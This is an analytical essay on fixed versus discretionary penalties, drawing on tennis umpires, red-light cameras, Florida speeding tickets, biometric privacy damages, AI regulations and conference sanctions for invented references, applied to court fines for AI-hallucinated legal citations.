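*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment that tested the general idea by giving workers in Chinese factories a bonus for quantity alone. Management could see how much each worker produced but not how well. The researchers hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge, and found that workers gave up quality for quantity. The effect was statistically significant only for workers whose base pay was a flat rate, not for those who already earned a piece rate.

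Piece-rate workers already had a reason to put quantity first, so the bonus may have changed less for them. If so, a court's first tariff would be more likely to divert effort than a later increase. The evidence for this kind of trade-off is less consistent than the theory suggests. In an earlier version of their paper with the same title, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) presented their sharp result as an exception to most previous studies.

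A study of tennis umpires comes closer to checking, because umpires have to make correct judgements and a machine then exposes their mistakes. Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras to calculate where a ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. From 2006, players at top tournaments could challenge a call, and Hawk-Eye's result appeared on a large screen for the crowd to see. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) compared 109 men's singles matches from before players could challenge calls with 589 from afterwards. Hawk-Eye had already recorded the earlier matches for broadcasters, so the researchers could count the umpires' mistakes in both periods.

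Before the change, umpires got about 14 percent of close calls (balls landing within 100 millimetres of the line) wrong. Afterwards the rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, a relative drop of 8 percent. The improvement might be chance, since it is not statistically significant once the researchers account for differences between points and matches.

The change in the type of mistake is much clearer. For balls that landed out by less than 20 millimetres, the mistake rate rose by 34 percent, from about a quarter of calls to about a third. It fell for balls that landed just inside the line. Umpires called "in" on 49 percent of the closest balls, up from 43 percent. The shift took more than a year to develop fully.

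Almog and colleagues explain the change in umpires' mistakes by what happens after a successful challenge. If the umpire wrongly called a ball in, the challenger wins the point. If the umpire wrongly called it out, the call has already stopped the rally, which can't be restarted. The umpire must then choose between replaying the point and awarding it to the challenger, and one of the players is often furious. The researchers estimated that umpires came to care 37 percent more about wrongly calling a ball out. Umpires made that mistake less often, but more often made the less disruptive mistake of wrongly calling a ball in.

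The results for serves and other shots also fit the idea that spare capacity matters. On a serve, umpires know where to look and are probably concentrating hard already. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024), this may be why they could not become more accurate on the closest serves, where mistakes rose by 22.9 percent. On other shots they had more room to improve, and their mistakes on close calls fell by about 17 percent. Umpires judging serves therefore resemble the checker with one hour more than the checker who can buy more time, whom they resemble when judging other shots.

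The resemblance is limited because the umpires faced embarrassment instead of a fine, and the tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess them in these years. Players also challenged the two kinds of mistake at similar rates, about 45 percent of the wrong "out" calls and 42 percent of the wrong "in" calls, so the mistakes differed mainly in their consequences for the umpire. For a lawyer, errors differ more in how likely someone is to find them. The expected penalty depends on both its severity and the chance of detection, so a difference in either should have a similar effect on someone who calculates it. Lawyers who feel safe because nobody reads the cases may not calculate in this way.

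The umpires also did not move time from one task to another. Almog and colleagues concluded that umpires saw the closest balls about as well as before but changed which call they favored when unsure, which takes no effort. A lawyer cannot avoid misdescribing a case this way, except perhaps by deleting a doubtful citation. The study therefore supports the claim that unequal penalties change the mix of errors, but it provides little evidence on whether they cut the time people spend on careful reading. Its design is also fairly weak, because it compares earlier tournaments with later ones and has too few later matches without challenges to serve as a control group.

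Players and spectators still benefited, because Hawk-Eye corrected many of the umpires' mistakes. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that "final decisions are way better". Courts have no equivalent way to correct misdescribed cases unless somebody reads the cases. A court's fixed penalty for invented cases is more like a red-light camera fine, which is a fixed amount for one violation that a machine records reliably.

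## Traffic enforcement: fixed fines, cameras and officers' discretion

A red-light camera photographs every car that enters an intersection after the light has turned red. Someone checks that the photograph shows a red light and a readable licence plate, and the registered owner gets a fixed fine in the post. The fine is the same whether the car narrowly missed a pedestrian or crossed an empty road. A highway patrol officer in Florida has more discretion. State law bases the fine for speeding on the driver's speed, but the officer can write a lower speed on the ticket than the driver was doing, give a warning instead, or let the driver go.

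Drivers caught by a camera receive a fixed fine, while police officers can use discretion. Police record accidents whether or not anyone gets a ticket, so economists have been able to measure how each system affects road safety.

### Houston's red-light cameras

Houston installed cameras at 20 intersections in 2006 and at 46 more in 2007. The city posted signs to warn drivers and charged $75 per violation. Voters ended the program in November 2010. Gallagher and Fisher (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks*, studied how accidents changed after the city switched the cameras off.

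The cameras had changed the expected penalty almost entirely through detection. Without a camera, a driver who ran a red light got a ticket only if a police officer was watching, but a camera raised the chance to nearly 100 percent. In an earlier version of the paper, Gallagher and Fisher (2017) report that a single camera intersection produced 17,055 tickets in the program's final financial year, while police wrote 17,282 in the whole city in the first year without cameras. Houston issued about 800,000 tickets but collected roughly three-quarters of their face value, about $44 million.

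Drivers learned quickly to avoid the fines. In Dallas, where the fine was also $75, a camera intersection produced more than 6,000 tickets on average in its first year and about 66 percent fewer in its second. But fewer drivers running red lights does not necessarily mean fewer accidents. A driver close to the intersection when the light turns yellow can carry on, which saves time but risks a fine and a collision with cross traffic, or brake, which risks a collision from behind. A camera makes a fine more likely but doesn't make braking any safer, so some drivers will brake when carrying on would have been safer. The benefit of having fewer drivers run red lights may also be small, because most who do so enter just after the light changes, before the cross traffic has started to move.

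Gallagher and Fisher studied the removal of Houston's cameras because comparing accidents before and after installation gives misleading results. Cities tend to put cameras where accidents have recently been frequent, and after an unusually bad year the number usually falls anyway. Houston seems to have chosen sites that had many accidents in 2003. San Antonio never had cameras, yet accidents at its 66 most dangerous intersections of 2003 fell by about half by 2010, much as they did at Houston's camera sites. The removal had little to do with accident figures, since residents voted for it by 53 to 47 percent after a campaign that called the cameras a way to raise money. The police department and the mayor's office opposed the removal.

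The researchers used police records from 2003 to 2014, which gave the coordinates of every reported accident. They counted the accidents within 200 feet of each intersection and compared the camera sites with similar Houston intersections that had never had a camera. *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras* (Morel, 2020) reports that angle collisions, in which one car typically hits the side of another, rose by about 26 percent after the cameras were removed. All other collisions fell by 19 percent, and the total did not detectably change.

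Angle collisions rose by a larger percentage than other collisions fell, but the total did not increase because angle collisions made up only about a third of accidents at these intersections. If a group of intersections had 32 angle collisions and 68 others with cameras, these percentages would give about 40 and 55 without cameras. The total would fall from 100 to about 95, a change too small to distinguish from normal variation in accident figures.

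Angle collisions are also more dangerous, so the cameras could have prevented injuries without reducing the total number of collisions. Gallagher and Fisher found no evidence that they did. Their best estimate is that the program did more harm than good even before counting its running costs, but the range of plausible values is wide and includes a benefit large enough to justify the cameras.

Dallas kept its cameras throughout, so its camera sites offer a second guide to what would have happened in Houston without the vote. Compared with Dallas, angle collisions in Houston hardly changed after the cameras were removed and other collisions fell by 28 percent, according to the 2017 version. When the researchers chose the Houston intersections by their accident records from before the program began, angle collisions rose by 10 percent and others fell by 9 percent, but neither change was statistically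 significant. All three comparisons suggest that the cameras increased non-angle collisions, but the results differ on whether they prevented many angle collisions.

### Do other camera studies agree?

Ko, Geedipally and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of red light running camera systems installation and then deactivation*, studied 48 of Houston's camera intersections and concluded that the cameras had made them safer. Crashes involving a driver who ran a red light fell by 37 percent after the cameras came on and rose by 20 percent after they went off. Right-angle crashes among these rose by 23 percent after the cameras went off, close to the other study's 26 percent. The two teams differ mainly in which crashes they counted. A count of red-light-running crashes leaves out those in which a driver stops for the light and is hit from behind, and Ko and colleagues also found that rear-end crashes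 causing injury or death fell once the cameras were off.

Ko and colleagues predicted how many crashes each intersection would have had without a camera by averaging its own past record with a forecast based on similar intersections. Gallagher and Fisher (2019) object in an appendix that the forecast got only 3 to 6 percent of the weight, so the prediction rested almost entirely on the bad years that had led the city to install the cameras. When they tried the method on simulated accidents and cameras that had no effect, it consistently found a benefit. This objection seriously weakens the 37 percent figure but affects the 20 percent figure much less, because a vote decided when the cameras were turned off.

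Reviews of the wider research are more favourable to cameras. Cohn, Kakar and colleagues (2020), in *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, combined results from 38 studies. Cameras were associated with 24 percent fewer right-angle crashes, 20 percent fewer injury crashes and 19 percent more rear-end crashes. The effect on total crashes was unclear. Most of the studies had weak methods, and those that controlled better for other influences found no statistically significant fall in right-angle crashes.

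A later analysis, Hu and Cicchino's (2025) *Impact of automatic emergency braking on the benefits of red-light safety cameras*, combined 35 earlier studies and did find a fall in total crashes, of 7 percent. Injury crashes fell by 19 percent, while rear-end crashes rose by 21 percent. They expect the rise in rear-end crashes to shrink to 13.5 percent once every car can brake automatically. Some of the strongest evidence for cameras concerns deaths. Hu and Cicchino (2017), in *Effects of turning on and off red light cameras on fatal crashes*, studied 14 large American cities that ended their camera programs between 2010 and 2014. Fatal red-light-running crashes were 30 percent more common than expected had the cameras stayed. Across all 19 cities that had ended programs, the increase was 18 percent and not statistically significant.

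Whether cameras make roads safer overall is still disputed, and they may well prevent serious injuries. But studies on both sides find more rear-end crashes where there are cameras. A fixed fine for one violation made drivers accept more of a risk that carried no fine. Lawyers can respond to a fixed fine in the same way, even when they aren't short of time. A lawyer who finds an invented case can replace it with a real one on roughly the same subject without reading it. That removes the error that carries a $500 fine but may leave a misdescribed case in its place.

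Cameras that detect more kinds of violation may avoid this problem. Cheng, Dong and Pang (2025), in *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety*, studied a large city in southern China that had older cameras that detect a few kinds of violation and newer ones that use machine learning to detect many. Total accidents near the newer cameras fell by an average of 8.3 percent compared with intersections that had no cameras or only the older ones. The newer cameras also film continuously, which helps establish who caused an accident, so broader detection may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the result is encouraging for courts that might use software to check whether cases are quoted and described accurately, as well as whether they exist.

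### Florida's discounted speeding tickets

Florida's speeding fines rise in steps, including a $75 increase at ten miles an hour over the limit. About a third of the tickets its highway patrol writes are for exactly nine miles an hour over, while fewer than 1 percent are for eight or ten. Officers create this pattern by writing nine when the driver was going faster, which reduces the fine; drivers could hardly create it themselves.

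Goncalves and Mello (2025), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, studied almost 1.7 million speeding tickets written by 1,960 officers between 2007 and 2016. About a quarter of the officers almost never lowered the recorded speed to nine mph over the limit, which reduces the fine. The others did this for some drivers and not for others. Fines went to the county, so neither the officers nor the patrol received any of the money. The researchers think the officers mainly wanted to avoid traffic court, where they have to appear if a driver contests a ticket. About 26 percent of drivers stopped by lenient officers contested their tickets, and being charged the full fine raised that rate by about 11 percentage points.

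Drivers who paid higher fines reoffended more, but this doesn't show that higher fines make people drive worse, because officers tended to give the full fine to worse drivers. To isolate the effect of the fine, the researchers compared drivers who happened to be stopped by strict officers with drivers who happened to be stopped by lenient ones, in the same county, on the same type of road, in the same month and on the same kind of shift. They measured each officer's strictness by the share of that officer's other tickets that were for ten miles an hour or more over the limit.

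Comparing strict and lenient officers works only if they stop similar drivers. Officers weren't assigned to drivers at random, but strict officers wrote about as many tickets as lenient ones, and their drivers had similar records before the stop. The full fine was about $125 higher than the discounted one, and it reduced a driver's chance of another traffic offence in the following year by 1.6 percentage points. Most of the reduction was in speeding offences, whose likelihood fell by about 8.5 percent, and the effect faded after a year. Drivers who paid the full fine were also slightly less likely to be in a crash. Both groups faced the same penalties for their next offence, so the difference came from the experience of paying more.

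### Why the discounts reduced safety

The 1.6-point figure describes drivers whose fine depended on which officer stopped them. If a state abolished the discount, everyone who now gets it would face a higher fine, and those drivers might respond differently. Goncalves and Mello therefore looked at officers who always gave the full fine and officers who always gave the discount. Reoffending rates among the drivers these officers stopped show how often people would reoffend if everyone paid the full fine or if everyone got the discount. They could then compare both rates with the actual rate, and use statistical models to check that the answer did not depend on a few unusual officers.

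They found that without discretion, reoffending would be 2.2 percent lower than it was. Moving every driver from the discount to the full fine would lower it by 3.4 percent. The table shows these percentages as numbers of drivers, for a group in which 1,000 would reoffend if everyone got the discount.

| Who pays the full fine | Drivers who reoffend |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 |
| The drivers whom officers choose | 988 |
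| The same number of drivers, chosen at random | 977 |
| Everybody | 966 |

Officers gave most drivers the full fine but achieved only about a third of the possible reduction. They seem to have picked out the worst drivers fairly well. If the drivers given the full fine had received the discount, they would have reoffended about 15 percent more often than the drivers who did receive it. But the worst drivers changed their behaviour least when the fine went up, so a lottery would have done better. The drivers who got the discount would have responded about twice as strongly as the average. The same pattern held for first-time offenders and for experienced officers alone.

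Goncalves and Mello do not conclude that the officers were wrong. Many people would say that a habitual speeder deserves the higher fine, and a state may want its police to act on that view even if that makes the roads somewhat less safe. About half of the gain from ending discretion comes from charging more people the full amount, regardless of whom officers choose. A fixed fine at the discounted rate would be worse than the officers' choices (first row of the table), so the study supports a fixed fine only if it is high enough.

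Ending the discount would also lead more drivers to contest their tickets, which would take up court time. The study cannot show how discretion affects people who never get a ticket but hear how the police treat those who do.

In *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021), the same two economists also found that Florida's officers gave the discount to minority drivers less often than to white drivers. They estimated that 42 percent of officers discriminated. A fixed fine would stop officers from choosing who gets a discount, but they would still decide whom to stop.

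### Should drivers know where the police are?

Houston used signs to show drivers exactly where the cameras were. Police could instead keep the locations secret. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asked when each approach works better and applied the answer to school exams.

Suppose ten officers can each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, and the fine is $200. If drivers do not know where the officers are, the chance of getting caught on any mile is one in ten and the expected fine is $20. A driver who values speeding at $10 a mile will obey the limit everywhere, while one who values it at $50 will speed everywhere. If the police announce the ten miles, both drivers obey the limit there and speed on the other 90. Secrecy is therefore much better for the first driver, and announcing is slightly better for the second. In general, with *G* officers, *Z* miles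 and a fine of *K*, secrecy deters a driver who gains *V* per mile if

*K* × *G* / *Z* > *V*.

When the police cannot meet that condition, they do better to concentrate the threat where drivers can see it.

An exam can likewise cover only part of a subject. If any topic might come up, students who learn easily will study all of them, but students who find learning hard may study nothing, because the chance that a given topic appears is too small to justify the effort. Lazear concluded that teachers should tell the second group exactly what the test requires. Those students will then learn what is on the test, though they will ignore everything else, which is the usual complaint about teaching to the test.

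Police can concentrate enforcement at particular times as well as in particular places. In *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) showed that the best strategy for minimising crime can include occasional, randomly timed periods of especially heavy surveillance.

Lawyers already expect courts to check that cited cases exist, because a clerk can search for a case name in seconds. Courts could also announce which cases they will read closely. Suppose a brief cites 40 cases, each with a one in five chance of being misdescribed, and reading a case costs the lawyer $100 in time. The court fines lawyers $1,000 per misdescription but has time to read only four of the cases. If it picks them at random, skipping a case costs the lawyer an average of 0.1 × 0.2 × $1,000 = $20 in fines, so the lawyer reads none. If it announces that it will read the four cases most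 important to the argument, skipping one of those costs an average of $200, so the lawyer reads all four but none of the other 36. With random selection, the lawyer would read all 40 only if the fine were above $5,000.

### From speeding tickets to citations

A radar gun gives the same speed whoever holds it. When Florida officers had no radar gun, the speeds they wrote down clustered at multiples of five, which suggests they were rounding. Deciding whether a brief misdescribes a case takes judgment, so a court cannot impose fines for misdescriptions as mechanically as a red-light camera system does for running a light.

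Florida's officers had exact speed measurements and the law set the fine for each speed, but they still used discretion by changing the speed on the ticket. Judges with a tariff can similarly decide which errors to count, as the Oregon judges did in *Doiban* when they left the misdescribed cases out of the sum. Those judges explained their decision in a published opinion, whereas nobody can tell from a ticket for nine miles an hour over the limit whether the officer changed the speed. If other courts leave errors uncounted without saying so, their penalties will look more uniform than they are.

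Judges also resemble the officers in whom they punish most. They are hardest on lawyers who lie or repeat their errors, and often lenient with those who apologise. If lawyers respond as drivers did, a moderate fine would do more to change the behaviour of an apologetic lawyer than of one who has already paid tens of thousands of dollars in sanctions. But a judge's leniency, unlike the officers' discount, can give lawyers a reason to admit and correct a false citation before the court relies on it. Judges can also remove the worst offenders from a case or refer them for suspension, which protects the court even if nothing deters them. The Florida evidence is therefore a better argument against letting apologetic lawyers off with no penalty than against giving them a lower one.

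Researchers could detect the side effect of Houston's cameras because police reported rear-end collisions whether or not a camera had caught anyone. Courts have no comparable record of misdescribed cases. To find out whether a fine for invented cases had led lawyers to read less, someone would have to closely read a random sample of briefs from before and after the fine, and do the same for a court without one.

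## Regulatory fines: what counts as one violation, and who is inspected

If the law sets a fixed amount per violation, the total a company owes depends on how a court counts violations. When a camera photographs a car running a red light, that is clearly one violation. But a company that scans a worker's fingerprint twice a day for two years without permission may have broken the law once or a thousand times.

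### One worker or a thousand scans

Illinois has used both counts. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20*, people whose data a company takes without consent can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, or for their actual losses if those are higher. These sums are damages rather than fines, because the money goes to the person who sues. They still work much like a tariff, because the amounts are published and nobody has to prove a financial loss.

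In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that a company violates the law with every scan. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had estimated that counting this way could make it liable for up to $17 billion, according to Jaworski and Herman's *Each Scan an Accrual*. The majority acknowledged the estimate but thought the law's wording left them no choice.

White Castle and its supporters had warned of "annihilative liability", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*. In August 2024, legislators changed how violations are counted. A company that repeatedly collects the same fingerprint from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, and the person can recover at most once. In April 2026, a federal appeals court applied the new count to lawsuits already under way when the amendment passed.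 The judges reasoned that the amendment changed only the damages, not what companies must do, according to Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026).

Suppose an employer has 50 workers clock in and out by fingerprint, 250 days a year for two years, without ever asking for their consent. Each worker makes 1,000 scans, so the employer collects 50,000.

| Employer's state of mind | Owed if every scan counts | Owed if every person counts |
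|---|---|---|
| Negligent ($1,000) | $50 million | $50,000 |
| Reckless or intentional ($5,000) | $250 million | $250,000 |

If the employer also sent every scan to a payroll company without consent, that would be a separate kind of violation, and all four figures would double.

Counting violations per person fits what the employer did wrong, because fifty signed forms, one per worker, would have made all 50,000 scans lawful. But this method has the same weakness as the flat $500 that the Oregon Court of Appeals charged people who represented themselves. Once the employer has scanned a worker's finger without consent, the other 999 scans add nothing to the damages, so an employer who notices the mistake on the second day saves nothing by stopping, although a court can still order it to stop.

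Counting every scan gives the employer a strong reason to stop immediately, but it also produces sums that few judges would want to impose on a business with 50 workers. The Illinois judges seem to have seen this problem, because they also held that trial courts have discretion over the amount, as Inside Class Actions notes. When the unit is very small, the penalty is therefore no longer fixed. A judge who thinks $50 million is absurd has to choose another figure without a formula in the law.

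A sensible way to count AI errors would be by the number of checks the person skipped. One lookup exposes an invented case however often the brief cites it, so five citations to the same invented case should probably count as one error. Errors in describing real cases are harder to count. If three sentences about a real case each overstate what its judges decided, a court could find three false statements and fine the lawyer $3,000 at Oregon's rates. It could also decide that the lawyer would have avoided all three by reading the case once, and set the fine at $1,000. So even with a fixed fine per error, a court has more freedom over the total for misdescribed cases than for invented ones.

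### Fixed and variable penalties in one British law

Britain's Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008 lets ministers give a regulator the power to impose fixed monetary penalties, which ministers set in advance, and variable monetary penalties, which the regulator sets in each case. The Act followed *Regulatory Justice: Making Sanctions Effective*, a 2006 review that the government commissioned from Richard Macrory, a professor of environmental law.

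Macrory thought British regulators relied too heavily on criminal prosecution, which was too slow and expensive for minor breaches, so many went unpunished. In serious cases, the fine was sometimes smaller than what the business had gained by breaking the law. Macrory recommended fixed penalties for minor breaches because regulators could impose them quickly and cheaply. He recommended variable penalties for serious breaches so that regulators could take away the offender's gain and consider the harm, the offender's record and any attempt to put things right.

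The Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England, received powers to impose fixed and variable penalties in 2010. Its fixed penalty was £100 for an individual and £300 for a company, while its variable penalty could reach £250,000 until the government removed that limit in 2023. If a company saves £20,000 by ignoring a requirement, a £300 penalty leaves it £19,700 better off, even if the agency catches it every time. A variable penalty can recover the whole £20,000 and add a further amount as a deterrent.

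For either penalty, the regulator must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the company committed the offence. A fixed penalty therefore does not reduce the regulator's work in proving the offence. Oregon's tariff similarly saves a judge little time on misdescribed cases.

Macrory sorted breaches by seriousness. A court that copied the British system would probably set a fixed penalty for invented cases, because they are common and clear, and a variable one for misdescribed cases. But that would sort errors by how easy they are to prove rather than by how much harm they do.

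### What AI laws charge, and for what

The European Union's AI Act relies mostly on discretion. Its Article 99 sets three maximum fines: €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover for practices the Act bans, €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for giving authorities false or misleading information. The limit is the higher figure for a large company and the lower one for a small company. For most breaches, a company with a turnover of €2 billion can be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with €4 million up to €120,000. Each member state writes its own penalty rules within these limits.

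Within the ceilings, authorities must consider "all relevant circumstances of the specific situation", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*. The listed factors include how long the breach lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was deliberate, and whether the company reported it. This mostly avoids the Illinois problem, because a fine increases when more people are affected, but authorities don't have to multiply it by the number of people.

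The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can also charge a company for each day that a breach continues, up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €1 billion would pay up to about €137,000 a day. A daily charge gives the company a reason to fix the problem quickly, as counting each scan as a violation did in Illinois, but the total takes much longer to become absurd because one day can include many scans.

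New York City's Local Law 144 is closer to a fixed penalty per violation. It covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it on them. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and for each additional one on the same day, and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses unaudited software counts as a violation, and so does each missing notice.

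These units lead to lopsided penalties. An employer that uses an unaudited tool for 30 days risks up to $500 + 29 × $1,500 = $44,000. An employer with no earlier violations that fails to notify 1,000 candidates on a single day risks up to 1,000 × $500 = $500,000. The missing audit may do more harm, since nobody has tested whether the tool treats candidates fairly, but only the penalty for missing notices grows with the number of candidates.

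The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a general AI law, took effect in January 2026. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and must first give the offender 60 days to fix the problem. A court then imposes $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the offender could have fixed, $80,000 to $200,000 for each that nobody could fix, and $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues. The first range is so narrow that it is almost a fixed penalty, while the others leave the judge considerable discretion.

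| Law | What the penalty counts | A duty that is easy to verify | A question that is hard to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No fixed unit, apart from daily charges | Does a chatbot tell users that it is an AI? | Is human oversight adequate? |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Each day of use; each missing notice | Has the employer published an audit summary? | Does a person or the software really decide? |
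| Texas AI law | Each violation; each day if it continues | Does a state agency's chatbot say it is an AI? | Did the developer intend to discriminate? |

Human oversight is much harder to inspect than a missing notice, which an inspector can verify by opening a website. The EU Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, can understand its limits, avoid trusting its output out of habit, and override it. An inspector can confirm that a company has named an overseer, trained them and given them a way to stop the system. But the inspector would have to examine a sample of decisions to learn whether the overseer thinks about each one or just clicks "approve". A company could therefore spend its compliance budget on job titles and training certificates, which an inspector will see, and give the overseer too little time to think about each decision.

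No authority can yet fine a company under these oversight rules. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. But since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are talking to an AI and to label deepfakes.

One current rule depends on checking. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A regulator can see at once that an article has no label, but not whether an editor read it closely, skimmed it, or never opened it. The exemption therefore gives publishers a reason to review AI output, but also a reason to claim a review when they barely did one.

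New York's law has a similar gap. It applies only when software substantially assists or replaces a human decision, so an employer that says its recruiters make their own decisions can conclude that it needs no audit. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) report that a search of 391 employers' websites found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law and how many had decided that it did not apply to them.

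Even the easy duties require inspection. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The agency had also received only two complaints in two years, which is understandable because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved.

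Enforcement of the EU's AI Act has barely begun. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) dates the first real test of the Act to October.

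### Science's fixed sanctions for false references

Scientific conferences use a larger unit than the Oregon courts and reject a whole paper over a single reference to work that does not exist. ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, found such references in more than 100 papers that it had already accepted for 2026. Software flagged suspicious references, and senior organisers confirmed each one before rejecting the papers. Authors can resubmit, but only through the normal review process.

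ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, also rejects papers with invented references. It uses AI-detection software only to choose which papers its senior reviewers should examine, and it acts only if they find concrete evidence. Reviewers who submit a very poor review with false claims or invented references can also have their own paper rejected.

NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, preferred to judge each case individually. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examined 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers that the conference had accepted in 2025. Each paper had passed three to five expert reviewers, who had been told to watch for invented references. The NeurIPS board replied that such references do not necessarily invalidate a paper, because an author might only have asked an AI program to format a citation.

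In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) argues that conferences should treat invented references like invented experimental results, however many there are and however they got in. Jessica describes a friend who asked an AI program to fix the formatting of a correct reference list just before a deadline. The program added a paper that does not exist and named the friend as one of its authors. In Jessica's view, authors who use AI on their references and leave no time to check the result have not made accuracy a priority.

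Jessica is right that a formatting accident is a poor excuse, since looking up a title takes seconds. But the board also has a point that such an accident is weak evidence about whether the experiments are sound. A conference can therefore reasonably reject the paper for carelessness without concluding that the rest is wrong.

arXiv's one-year suspension sounds more uniform than it is. The announcement in May 2026 said that suspended authors would afterwards have to get every paper accepted by a reputable journal or conference before posting it, 404 Media reported. Two months later, arXiv's scientific director told the CERN Courier that this applies only in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and that three such papers are typically enough to lift it. The year is fixed, but arXiv has discretion over what follows.

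All these sanctions depend on someone finding the invented reference. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that authors included 146,932 invented ones in 2025. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

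The number of papers makes policing harder. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier (Gault, 2026). In October it limited every author to two new submissions a month. Previously, moderators decided for themselves whom to limit. The new cap is a rule in Kaplow's sense and, as rules often do, it also restricts people it isn't aimed at, such as a careful author with three good papers. But moderators can apply it without judging any paper's quality, and it may leave them more time to read the remaining submissions.

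Subtle errors rarely carry a comparable penalty. ACL's statement tells authors to confirm that every source exists and is relevant, but the conference rejected these papers only for sources that do not exist. ScienceAlert notes that nobody gets banned for using poor-quality evidence. Oregon's tariff does cover false statements about real cases. An author with one free hour before a conference deadline has good reason to spend it looking up references, but these sanctions provide no reason to reread the cited papers.

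That gap will matter more as authors change tools. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic AI search tools, which retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. These tools almost never invent a reference. Their remaining errors are small mistakes in the publication details and citations of real papers for claims they do not support.

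### Choosing whom to inspect

Regulators can rarely inspect everyone as often as they should, so they also need a way to choose whom to inspect. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether regulators choose well. Many industrial plants there pollute far more than the law allows, and the state's pollution board has too few inspectors to cover them all. The board can close a plant or cut off its electricity and water.

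*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment, run with the board, that aimed to double the inspection rate for some plants. According to a project summary of the same name from J-PAL, a research network, 960 heavily polluting plants were randomly divided into 481 that would receive extra inspections and 479 that would continue as before. Each plant in the first group was due at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each of the next three quarters, for an average of about three a year. The board's staff carried out the extra inspections but could not choose which plants got them.

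In an earlier version with the same title, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) report that plants selected for extra inspections were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for violating pollution standards. But the board found no additional extreme polluters, meaning plants that emitted at least five times the legal limit, and imposed no more of its costly penalties. Compliance rose only slightly, and average emissions did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

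The experiment added inspections and also took away the board's choice of where to send them. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a model of how the board picks plants and how plants respond. When the board chose which plants to inspect, half of them got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. In the model's simulations, inspections that the board assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

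The threefold difference comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model's assumptions, but it fits what happened in the field. The board reserved its costly penalties mainly for extreme polluters, so a random visit to a plant slightly over the limit usually ended in a citation that the plant could ignore.

Discretion over whom to inspect can be useful even where discretion over the fine is not. The Gujarat board chose which plants to inspect, and the dirtiest plants had the most pollution to cut and the most to fear from an inspector. In Florida, officers chose the penalty, and they tended to give the full speeding fine to the drivers whose behavior it changed least.

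A court could combine a fixed fine with discretion over which briefs to check. Suppose lawyers file 100 briefs, ten of them contain one misdescribed case each, and a law clerk has time to read ten briefs closely. If the clerk picks at random, each misdescribed case has a one in ten chance of being found, and Oregon's $1,000 fine becomes an expected penalty of $100. If the clerk picks the ten most suspicious briefs and half of them contain a misdescribed case, the clerk finds five of the ten errors, and the expected penalty rises to $500 without the judge changing the fine.

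This works only if the clerk's suspicions are fairly accurate. In Gujarat, the board had poor information about each plant's pollution, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Lawyers could also learn what makes a brief look suspicious and avoid it. arXiv already has this problem. Its scientific director told the CERN Courier that its detection tools have a short useful life because AI programs change and authors adapt. Selection can also be unfair, since an inspector might spare a friend or pursue a rival, and a clerk might read a small firm's briefs more sceptically than a famous firm's. Random selection prevents this unfairness, but most inspections then fall on people who have done little wrong.

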